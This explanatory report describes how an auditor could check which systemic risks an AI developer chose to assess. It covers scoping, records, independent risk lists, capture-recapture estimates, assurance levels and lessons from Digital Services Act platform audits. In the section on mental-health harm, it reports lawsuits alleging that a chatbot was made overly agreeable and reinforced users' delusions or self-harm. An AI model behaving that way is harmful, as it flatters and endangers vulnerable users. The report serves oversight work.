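Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of AI developers follow standard steps, from agreeing the scope to reporting the results. An audit of risk selection could go in this order:

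1. Agree on the scope, criteria and access with the company.
2. Get information about the model and its users, and compile a separate list of risks.
3. Get the company's lists and records, and reconstruct how it made its decisions.
4. Compare the two lists to find omissions.
5. Test the company's reasons for dropping risks.
6. Let the company correct factual mistakes.

The auditor should finish their own list before seeing the developer's, because people who have just read a list tend to come up with similar items. Most large developers publish their main risk categories, so the separation can't be perfect, but the auditor can at least work without seeing the full candidate list or the company's reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions and standards before they know the results, as scientists do when they register a study in advance. Depositing a dated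 copy of the auditor's list with a third party would serve the same purpose.

Scope matters most at the start of an audit. If the contract covers only the "identified systemic risks", the auditor won't see what the company dropped, so the contract should also cover the list of candidate risks and its drafts. It should name the models, include the company's internal use of them, and set a cut-off date. Auditors who know what happened later can easily blame people for not predicting it, so they should judge each decision by the evidence available at the time and then ask whether the company reconsidered when new evidence arrived.

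Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of an audit as they go. An auditor might discover midway that the company has licensed its model to a toy manufacturer, and the contract should let the auditor ask about that.

### Records, secrets and hazardous details

The auditor would need several kinds of records, most of which a developer that follows the Code should have in some form.

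| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Candidate list and earlier drafts | Which risks the team considered, and when any of them disappeared |
| Reasons for dropping each risk | Whether the company applied the legal definition or some other test |
| Minutes and decision logs | Who decided, who objected and what evidence they had |
| Logs of incidents and near misses | Which harms the company already knew about |
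| Usage data | Whether the company's assumptions about its users were correct |
| Staff interviews | Doubts and informal decisions that nobody wrote down |

The incident logs should be the most complete records, because the European Commission's Code requires signatories to document the chain of events behind a serious incident, its root cause and any related pattern of near misses, and to keep this material for at least five years. The lists of candidate risks may be less complete. Signatories must keep track of "key decisions", but a company could argue that dropping one of 40 candidates was not a key decision, and the Code does not expressly require it to keep drafts. An auditor who arrives a year later may find only the final list, so a company that expects an audit should agree in advance to save earlier versions.

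To protect commercial secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, under nondisclosure agreements. They give the example of company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads confidential documents but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Most of the audit team doesn't need to see hazardous details, such as how a model might help someone make a nerve agent. One or two specialists could read the full memo and tell their colleagues whether its reasoning is sound.

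Users' conversations raise a privacy problem, but the auditor often needs only totals. It could write a query, such as one that counts the accounts using a companion app for more than three hours a day, and watch the company run it. Brundage and colleagues also propose AI-generated summaries of material too sensitive to share. A summary can leave out the one awkward sentence in a long email thread, so the auditor should compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

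Some of these protections conflict with good auditing. The Illinois law will allow companies to forbid auditors from taking notes, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it. As one compromise, auditors could store their notes at the company's premises and keep control of them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor treat a company's refusal to give access as evidence against it if the company lacks adequate justification, which is called drawing an adverse inference. A refusal can be justified, since privacy laws restrict access to some data and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

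### Reconstructing the developer's decisions

The auditor can put the drafts in date order and follow each risk through them. For example, if emotional dependence is on the January draft, has an estimated testing cost beside it in February and is gone by March, the auditor knows which meeting to ask about, though the sequence doesn't prove that the company dropped the risk to save money.

The auditor should hold separate interviews with the people who attended, any specialists whose advice the team rejected and, if possible, former employees. People may be reluctant to criticise their managers. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the auditor could ask for the results. If half the safety team had said they would hesitate to object, a lack of objections in the minutes would be weak evidence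 that the team agreed.

Who took part in identifying the risks also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks focus mainly on what models can do and tend to do. This focus can obscure the effects of how companies configure a model, who gets access to it and which products it goes into. A team made up only of AI researchers might carefully examine whether a model can design a virus but never consider what happens when a manufacturer puts it in a talking toy. If nobody from sales or product design took part, the auditor should look harder for such omissions.

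### Compiling a separate list

Past incidents are a good place to start because they show what has already gone wrong. Experts easily overlook even common failures, as *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) illustrates. Two teams of staff at English hospitals had each listed the ways in which prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics could go wrong. The study checked their lists against three years of incident reports.

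Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the database. The sample is small, but this simple check exposed a failure that two groups of professionals had missed.

For AI models, the auditor could search incident databases, court filings, complaints and news reports. The Code already tells signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers when they track serious incidents, so the company should have much of this material. Past incidents reveal little about dangers that have not happened yet, so for those the auditor needs research papers, forecasts and interviews with experts on the possible harms.

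Recruiting those experts may be difficult. Shebl and colleagues invited 56 health professionals who had not joined the teams to comment on the results, and only three replied. One of them still identified important failures that the teams had missed, including not checking for allergies.

Catalogues of risks can fill some of the remaining gaps. The best known, the MIT AI Risk Repository, contains more than 1,600 risks from published research, sorted into 24 categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper that introduced it, found that none of the catalogue's source documents covered all 24. The median document covered eight, so a developer that relied on a single respected paper would probably overlook most of the categories. Narrower catalogues can help with particular subjects. MITRE ATLAS, for example, covers methods of attacking AI systems but would be little help in finding harms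 from ordinary use.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) has already compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the catalogue's 24 categories. The paper concluded that the framework did not prioritise 21 of them for evaluation, including "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to emotional dependence.

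That number would be a poor audit finding on its own. The categories include "competitive dynamics" and "AI welfare and rights", which a developer could reasonably decide are not systemic risks of its model. The categories also differ in breadth, and one covers both cyberattacks and weapons, which are two of OpenAI's three main categories. Coggins and colleagues worked from the risks OpenAI had chosen to prioritise, because the company has not published the candidates it considered. An auditor with the candidate list could tell which of the 21 OpenAI had rejected and which it had never discussed.

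### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing two lists can't reveal a risk that is on neither of them. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

In capture-recapture, several people inspect the same document, and the overlap between the defects they find indicates how many they missed. Software inspectors have used this method since 1992, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026). Nobody appears to have published work applying it to lists of AI risks, so the following example is only an illustration.

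The formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of risks on the developer's candidate list, n2 is the number on the auditor's list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. If the developer lists 40 risks, the auditor lists 30 and the two lists have 24 in common, then:

N = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The developer found 24 of the auditor's 30 risks, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all risks, its 40 risks are 80% of 50, and it missed about 10. The auditor found six of those 10, which leaves about four that neither found. Takamatsu and colleagues use a slightly different version of this calculation, the Chapman formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives almost the same total, 49.8.

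The estimate is much less certain than it looks. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but teams that read the same papers will tend to find the same risks and overlook the same ones. If shared reading raised the overlap from 24 to 28, N would fall to about 43, and the developer would appear to have missed only three risks, although the real number had not changed. Differences in visibility also make N too low, because well-known risks such as biological weapons will be on almost every list and an obscure risk may be on none.

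Other errors make N too high. Takamatsu and colleagues describe "ghost" animals, which ecologists create when they misread a genetic sample and record an individual that doesn't exist. Nobody can catch it again, so the population looks larger than it is. An implausible risk on the auditor's list has the same effect. If all six of the auditor's extra risks were implausible, removing them would leave 24 risks on its list, N would be 40, and the developer would have missed nothing.

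The result also depends on how finely each side divides its list. Suppose one of the auditor's six extra risks is emotional dependence, and the auditor splits it into separate entries for children, teenagers, adults and older people. The auditor's list grows from 30 to 33 and N rises to 55, though nobody has found a new risk. The auditor should put both lists at the same level of detail before counting. Two people should also match the entries independently, because "unhealthy attachment" and "emotional dependence" may be the same risk under different names.

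The hospital teams show how much real lists can differ. Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* summarises the original exercise, in which one team divided the process into 23 smaller steps and the other into 29. Each team identified about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 147, compared with the 83 the teams found between them. This estimate is probably too high, since the teams may have described some of the same failures differently. But both teams certainly missed something, because neither listed omitted doses.

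The formula can also make a list look more complete than it is when the two lists are not independent. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), a safety analyst and robotics experts held a workshop to list the hazards of a robot that worked near patients. The analyst then applied a more systematic method to the same robot. The new list contained every hazard from the workshop plus others, such as the robot disturbing medical staff during an emergency. Because the second list included everything on the first, the formula would imply that the second was complete. But the same analyst worked on both, so the lists were not independent.

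More lists would help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. An auditor could get four lists by starting with the developer's and asking three small groups, perhaps of clinicians, security specialists and people who work with children, to write their own without conferring.

Software inspectors use the estimate to decide whether to stop looking, and that would be its best use here. If it suggests that both sides have missed several risks, the auditor has a reason to search for another week. The estimate can't identify the missing risks or show that any of them is systemic, so the auditor should not present N as a measure of how good the developer's list is.

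### Testing the reasons for exclusion

A developer that considers 40 candidate risks and puts seven on its final list has excluded 33. The auditor could read all 33 explanations and investigate about 10 in depth. Most of those 10 should be the risks that could cause the most serious harm, but the auditor should choose a few at random so that the company can't predict which ones will be investigated.

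For each excluded risk, the auditor first asks whether the reason for excluding it is relevant to the legal definition of systemic risk. Companies rarely publish their reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found an unusually clear example in Cohere's framework. Cohere rejected radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI autonomy and self-replication, saying that studies of their likelihood were limited in "methodological maturity and transparency". Weak research makes a risk uncertain, but doesn't show that it is small. The Code, which Cohere has since signed, recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess. It also requires companies to include risks from weapons and loss of control, so Cohere could not use this reason to leave them out today.

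Next, the auditor checks the facts behind the reason. The auditor can check "Few of our customers are children" against usage data. Checking "Existing models can already do this" requires a comparison with existing models. If the company never made one, the auditor can run a small test or ask the company to run one.

An auditor can also check whether the company applied its reasons for exclusion consistently. Suppose a company dropped dangerous medical advice from its list of risks because people can find bad advice online, but kept financial fraud even though instructions for fraud are online too. There may be a good reason for the difference, and the company should be able to explain it.

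Auditors should be especially suspicious of scores because they make a judgement look like a measurement. The hospital teams rated each failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three ratings. The two teams studied the same process, but their totals were 1,165 and 4,518. Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between the teams' probability ratings and how often staff reported the failures.

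Multiplying ratings that only put failures in order is mathematically unsound, because a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. For example, if severity is the first of three ratings, 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point takes the first total to 256 but the second only to 216. If a developer dropped every risk that scored below 200, the auditor should check whether a one-point change in any rating would have reversed the decision.

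### A disputed exclusion: mental-health harm

Informed people could disagree about whether serious mental-health harm among chatbot users is a systemic risk. OpenAI's frameworks have no separate category for it and include no explanation for this, so an auditor would first have to find out whether the company had ever considered it.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that this encouraged people to trust it and use it longer. They also allege that it can reinforce delusions and has sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others.

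No court has ruled on these claims. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep adding safeguards. The suits concern consumer protection, so even a victory for the states would not establish that the harm is a systemic risk under European law.

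There is a good argument for selecting the risk. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, and the harm can be irreversible. The harm also grows with a model's reach, because a single update that made a chatbot more agreeable could affect all its users within hours. The risk could also increase with capability, because a model that remembers more, argues better and imitates sympathy more convincingly may influence a vulnerable person more strongly. The Code lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a possible source of systemic risk.

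The strongest argument against selecting it is that the harm may not be specific to the most advanced models. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote about harmful chatbot behaviour to companion services such as Character.ai and Replika as well as the largest developers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. If simpler chatbots can cause the same harm, the cause may be the product's design, such as a personality that always agrees. More capable models might even be safer, because they could be better at recognising a user in crisis.

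It is also hard to establish what a chatbot caused. If a service had 500 million weekly users and one in 1,000 showed signs of a crisis in a given week, that would be 500,000 people, but many of them would have been in crisis anyway. The company would need to know whether people got worse after using the chatbot, and whether this happened more often with newer models.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how a developer's newest model compares with an older one. The developer could test this by running the same long conversations on both, with simulated users who show signs of delusion. Both models should run without safeguards, in line with Hacker and colleagues' reading of the Code. If the newer model reinforced the delusions three times as often, the claim that the risk is not specific to advanced models would look weak, but if it did so less often, the exclusion would be much easier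 to defend. Simulations can't show what happens to real people over months, but they would be better evidence than an untested claim.

An auditor doesn't have to resolve the dispute to reach useful findings about the company's decision. Depending on the records, it might find that:

- the company has no record of considering mental-health harm, although it is one of the examples that signatories must draw on;
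- the company dropped the risk because older chatbots cause the same harm, but it never compared them with its own model;

- the company consulted psychiatrists, compared its models, addressed the contrary evidence and then dropped the risk.

The first two findings would show faults in the decision even if mental-health harm turned out not to be systemic. In the last case, an auditor who would have selected the risk might still conclude that the company's decision was reasonable.

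Dates make this kind of check more precise. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that seven suits in California claimed ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions. The letter from the 42 attorneys general followed a month later. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is dated 1 June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported later that month that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety.

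These warnings and the October suits all came before OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on 17 November. An auditor of that release could reasonably expect the company's records to show that someone had considered them when deciding which risks to assess, though OpenAI would not have to accept the allegations as true. The auditor could not expect this for a model released in early November 2025, but could ask whether the company had reconsidered since.

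The lawsuits could also make the records harder to obtain. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. With that much money at stake, a company's lawyers may advise staff to write less down, or may argue that memos about mental health are confidential legal advice. The auditor should ask for the factual parts of those memos and note anything the company withholds.

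### Letting the company correct the facts

Before finishing, the auditor should show the company its draft findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixed points at which a company can correct errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. This protects the company from careless mistakes by the auditor, such as reporting that nobody had considered self-harm when the team had discussed it at length under "vulnerable users".

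If the company disputes the auditor's judgement without identifying a factual error, for example by replying that mental-health harm is not systemic, the auditor can record the reply without changing the finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest including such replies in the final record where appropriate, so that readers can see the objections and how the auditor dealt with them. They also propose arbitration for disputes the two sides can't resolve, as long as it doesn't significantly delay the audit.

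If a document turns up at this stage, the auditor should check its file history to see when it was written. It may be a genuine memo that a busy team forgot to hand over. If the company wrote its reasons only after reading the draft findings, they may still justify leaving the risk off the next list, but they aren't evidence that the company had them when it made the original decision.

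## What the auditor would report and how far it can be relied on

After the company has corrected any factual errors, the auditor has to write conclusions that people outside the company can use. The auditor could conclude that the company followed its process, that the process was good enough, or that the company was wrong to drop a particular risk, but could not certify that the list of risks is complete. Readers would also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking, because the auditor might not be able to tell a company that hid an awkward draft from one that never wrote it.

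### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two degrees of confidence. For reasonable assurance, as the IAASB defines it, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the chance of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher chance of being wrong, and reports only whether anything turned up that suggests a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers. Applied to a list of risks, the two conclusions might read:

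- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the company identified its systemic risks in line with the criteria, in all material respects."
- **Limited assurance:** "Based on the work we did, nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the company departed from the criteria in any material respect."

Limited assurance is cheaper but poorly suited to finding missing risks. Omissions are easy to overlook, so "nothing has come to our attention" could mean that the list is good or that the auditor barely looked. Readers can't tell which unless the report describes the auditor's search, including the sources and experts consulted and the time spent.

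The Australian standards board (AUASB) says in its *Application and Other Explanatory Material* that readers need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them, and that sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough. Systemic risks can harm people across a whole continent, which favours reasonable assurance. Even then, the auditor gives an opinion based on particular procedures and evidence, not a guarantee.

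The company's claim also affects what the auditor has to prove, because the IAASB counts omissions as misstatements. If a company claims to have considered every example in the Code's Appendix 1.1, the auditor can check its records. If it claims to have listed every systemic risk its model poses, a single missing risk makes the claim false, so the auditor would have to rule out risks that nobody has thought of. If the company makes no usable claim, the auditor can assess its process directly against the criteria.

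### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI companies. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Typical access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company tells it | The model through a programming interface, some internal documents and a few key staff | Feasible, with early pilots completed |
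| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas it samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Decision records, past incidents, unredacted safety documents, staff from several departments and deeper access to models | Early to mid-2026, given investment in secure access and standard methods |
| AAL-3, high | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Any system, process or decision, and continuous access to internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
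| AAL-4, very high | Very little, though wholly new ways of cheating could still succeed | Unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on the computing hardware | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Those figures include extensive model testing, so an audit of risk selection alone might cost less.

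AAL-1 would be too shallow for that audit. If the company said its team had carefully considered emotional dependence, the auditor would largely have to believe it. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor would routinely see decision records and interview staff across departments, so it should be the minimum. It would be suited to detecting the most common kinds of carelessness, such as a risk that disappeared between drafts because nobody was responsible for it.

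An AAL-2 auditor could still miss deliberate concealment. If a manager deleted the January draft and told staff to discuss emotional dependence only by phone, the auditor might read meeting minutes for months without finding evidence of either. At AAL-3, the auditor could follow internal messages and watch decisions as the company made them, which would make such concealment much harder.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult to achieve at the time. Part of the difficulty is technical, such as tracking all of a company's computing power to detect undisclosed models. An auditor of risk selection could ask for AAL-3's access to people and messages without most of those technical measures. But it shouldn't call the result AAL-3, because a secret model could pose risks that appear in none of the records the auditor saw.

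### Possible conclusions about a list of risks

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric that covers both the maturity of a company's process and the quality of the results. An auditor of risk selection should keep the two apart as well, and might reach several of these conclusions about the same company:

- **The company followed its process.** It held the workshops and kept the records that its framework requires.
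- **The process was adequate.** It used suitable sources, people and methods for finding the model's systemic risks.
- **The company wrongly excluded a named risk.** For instance, its own usage data contradicted its reason for dropping emotional dependence.
- **The evidence was insufficient.** The company could not produce its candidate list, so the auditor can't judge what it dropped.

A single overall grade would hide the differences between these findings.

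An auditor who finds that a company wrongly excluded a risk should say whether they object only to the company's reason or believe that no qualified person could reasonably have excluded it. In the first case, the company should reconsider the risk and might find a better reason to exclude it.

The auditor's conclusion depends on how much evidence is missing. If the company has lost the minutes of one meeting, the auditor can usually give a qualified conclusion, which makes an exception for whatever those minutes would have shown. If the company withholds the whole candidate list, a qualified conclusion may not be enough. The IAASB then requires the auditor either to disclaim a conclusion, which means stating that it cannot reach one, or to withdraw where the law allows. If the auditor withdraws quietly, the public may never learn that an audit had begun, which might suit the company. The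 contract should therefore let the auditor announce its withdrawal and explain why.

### Why nobody can certify that nothing is missing

An accountant looking for unrecorded sales can start from delivery notes and check that each one appears in the accounts. Risks have no equivalent record, so the auditor can only compare the company's list with other lists, which may have the same gaps.

The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings, and that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. A list of risks can therefore become incomplete when customers find a new use for the model, even if the model hasn't changed.

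More access doesn't solve this problem. An AAL-4 auditor might find a memo that the company had hidden, but if nobody had thought of a danger, there would be no memo about it to find.

The auditor can report exactly what it did and found. It might write that it compared the company's list with three separate lists, five years of incident reports and research published before 1 November 2026, and found two risks that the company had never considered. Readers could then judge how thorough the search was.

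### Who would see the report

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to give the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. Specific wording would be especially valuable in these reports. The IAASB staff's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) leaves some of its model reports incomplete, partly to avoid encouraging boilerplate. "The company considered 40 risks, dropped 33 and gave written reasons for 21" would be much harder to copy into the next report than "The company considered a broad range of risks", which would fit almost any developer.

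Brundage and colleagues say the company's board and relevant executives should receive the full report, and regulators should too in some cases. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Illinois will go further by requiring companies to publish a redacted copy of each audit report.

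The AI Office should be among the regulators that receive the full report on risk selection, because it can act on an omission. The Code does not require this, so the audit contract would have to provide for it.

Companies could safely publish the names of most risks they dropped, but naming an overlooked method of attack before anyone had built a defence could help attackers. In that case, the summary could disclose that the auditor found a serious omission concerning security, and the company could publish the details once it had dealt with the problem. A company might understandably want to withhold a finding about mental-health harm because people suing it could use the finding in court, but that is a poor reason for redaction. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration or, once one exists, a standard-setting body.

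The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for outside evaluators working inside AI companies to keep full editorial control. It also calls for companies to let these evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. Auditors of risk selection could report such differences too. If a psychiatrist on the audit team thought the company had no good reason to drop emotional dependence from its list of risks and the lead auditor disagreed, readers should see both views.

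### How long a conclusion stays valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions the conclusion depends on, such as the model version and how the company deploys it, and to downgrade the conclusion when those conditions change. They also suggest checking slow-changing matters once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing matters continuously.

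A company's procedure for choosing risks would probably need a yearly review, while a new model should prompt another review of the list of chosen risks. Assumptions about users need closer attention. If a company left emotional dependence off its list because only 2% of conversations took place in companion apps, the auditor could write that figure into the report as a condition. If the share rose to 10%, the conclusion about that exclusion would no longer hold, but the rest of the report would still apply.

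The effect of an incident depends on what went wrong. If a company had already listed cyber offence as a risk, criminals using its model in a cyberattack would reveal little about its risk selection, though its tests or safeguards may have been poor. A cluster of users in crisis would matter much more if the company had dropped mental-health harm from its list. The cluster wouldn't prove that the original decision was unreasonable, but the company could no longer rely on the old audit to defend that decision.

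There is still no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A company that updates its model every week can't commission an audit every week, so it should agree with the auditor in advance on which changes will trigger a review.

### What should follow a negative finding

Companies may be able to fix a fault before the auditor publishes the results. This is good for safety, but the report should still describe the original fault. If a company added emotional dependence to its list of systemic risks a week before publication and the auditor mentioned only the new list, readers wouldn't learn that the company's process had missed the risk.

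The company's response might be proportionate to the auditor's finding. A company with poor records would repair them before its next assessment. One that had given a bad reason for dropping a risk would reconsider the decision within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and send the auditor its new reasons. If the auditor found that no reasonable team could have dropped the risk, the company would give that risk the full assessment that the Code requires for listed risks, and delay any unreleased model until it had the results. A model already in use might need temporary limits, such as keeping children off the companion apps.

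The auditor should then check whether the company has carried out the remedy and whether the same mistake affected other exclusions. If the team dropped one risk because of an old estimate of user numbers, it might have dropped others for the same reason.

No current law or pledge clearly requires a developer to add a risk because an auditor recommends it. The European Commission can demand changes, which is another reason to send it the full report.

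### The danger of false confidence

An audit could make people trust a company more than they should. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that words such as "auditing" and "assurance" risk losing their meaning. A customer who hears that an outside firm "audited" a model's risks may assume that the firm found the model safe, even if the firm only read the minutes of some workshops.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes three ways a badly designed system of outside assessment could fail: it could overlook the most consequential ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

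To avoid those failures, an audit of risk selection would have to examine how the model could cause harm in real use, include the people most likely to suffer that harm, and serve the public as well as the company. The first two requirements fit the audit's purpose well, but an auditor who only counted workshops would meet neither. The third is harder to meet because, after a disaster, a company's lawyers could present a favourable audit as proof that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

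Narrow conclusions with clear limits reduce this danger. "The company followed its procedure for this model, but we did not assess whether the procedure was adequate" is harder to misuse than "independently audited". But limits help only if people read them, and a press release may quote just the first half of that sentence. The auditor should state the main limits in the first lines of the public summary, including that no audit can show the list of risks to be complete. The contract should also allow the auditor to publicly correct misleading claims about its work.

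Some readers would still trust the company too much. An auditor who named the risks that nobody had tested for would give them reason to be cautious. But if the auditor approved the paperwork and said nothing about the list of risks, readers could end up worse informed than if there had been no audit.

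## Audits of risk identification on online platforms, in sustainability reporting and on railways

Independent auditors already check how the largest online platforms identify systemic risks. Most have examined the companies' procedures and said little about whether the companies left out a risk. The European Commission exposed the most serious failures through its own investigations. Auditors of sustainability reports and assessors of railway projects do similar work under other rules. The railway rules are the closest model for an audit of AI risk selection, because they require engineers to record the hazards they decide not to pursue.

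### The rules for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists four broad categories of risk: illegal content, and harm to fundamental rights, to public debate and elections, and to minors and people's well-being. Under Article 37, each company must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year.

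The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out what the auditor must examine. It covers how the company identified its risks and "whether the risks are appropriately identified", so the auditor has to judge adequacy as well as adherence. The auditor also looks at:

- the company's sources of information, including scientific research;
- whether it considered how use of the service differs between regions and languages;
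- whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected;
- whether it preserved the supporting documents, which it must keep for at least three years.

An auditor of AI risk selection could use this list almost unchanged. In the companion app example, the auditor would apply the third item by asking whether the developer had spoken to heavy users or their families before it dropped emotional dependence as a risk.

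For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. But the regulation also directs auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor considers poor, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". For example, a platform whose benchmark is one workshop a year could receive that conclusion by holding the workshop.

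### What the auditors concluded

The first audit reports covered 19 services and came out in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. Among the social media platforms, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

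*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports. Most conclusions on Article 34 and Article 35 (measures to reduce the risks) were positive or positive with comments. Only X received any negative conclusions. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to give an opinion because the Commission was investigating.

The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives these results for the two main parts of Article 34:

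| Conclusion | Identifying and assessing risks, Article 34(1) | Considering what influences them, Article 34(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 32% | 41% |
| Positive with comments | 45% | 36% |
| Negative | 5% | 5% |
| No conclusion | 18% | 18% |

With so few services, 5% is a single platform. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in how people see these audits, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

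In the first year, auditors commented on Article 34 for half of the services, mainly because those services lacked a formal process with training, controls and written procedures. In the second year, auditors asked for better documentation, especially of how new products affect risk. A platform could follow all of this advice without adding a risk to its list.

Albert gives the example of the first-round auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, who each recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None said that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

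### The auditor who disagreed

FTI went further under the same rules when it audited X. It found gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from data but couldn't produce it.

FTI also questioned X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk. An auditor of AI risk selection would look for the same kind of omission. For example, a developer that added a memory feature to make a chatbot safer for people in crisis could overlook the risks the feature creates.

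X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG counted no negative conclusions for X on any individual duty in the second round of audits.

Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X replaced the auditor that had made the most severe criticism of any platform's risk assessment. X may have had reasons other than this criticism, and the DSA does not require companies to keep the same auditor.

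### Why most audits found so little

One reason is that auditors avoided interpreting the law. Holznagel found that EY's report on Facebook used the text of the DSA as its audit criteria and added "management's definition" where Meta had one. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor can hardly conclude that a company failed to act "diligently" without deciding what that word requires.

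In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons given for each risk's probability and severity scores. Its report does not make clear whether EY questioned any of them or formed its own view of YouTube's risks. EY also declined to give assurance on the design and operation of the algorithms, although recommendation algorithms are among the most likely sources of systemic risk on a video platform.

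Auditors had some excuse in the first year, because the duties were new and there were no agreed benchmarks. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) also found that many of the platforms' own benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit. Seventeen of the 19 reports relied on ISAE 3000, which requires suitable criteria, so using that standard evidently doesn't guarantee good criteria.

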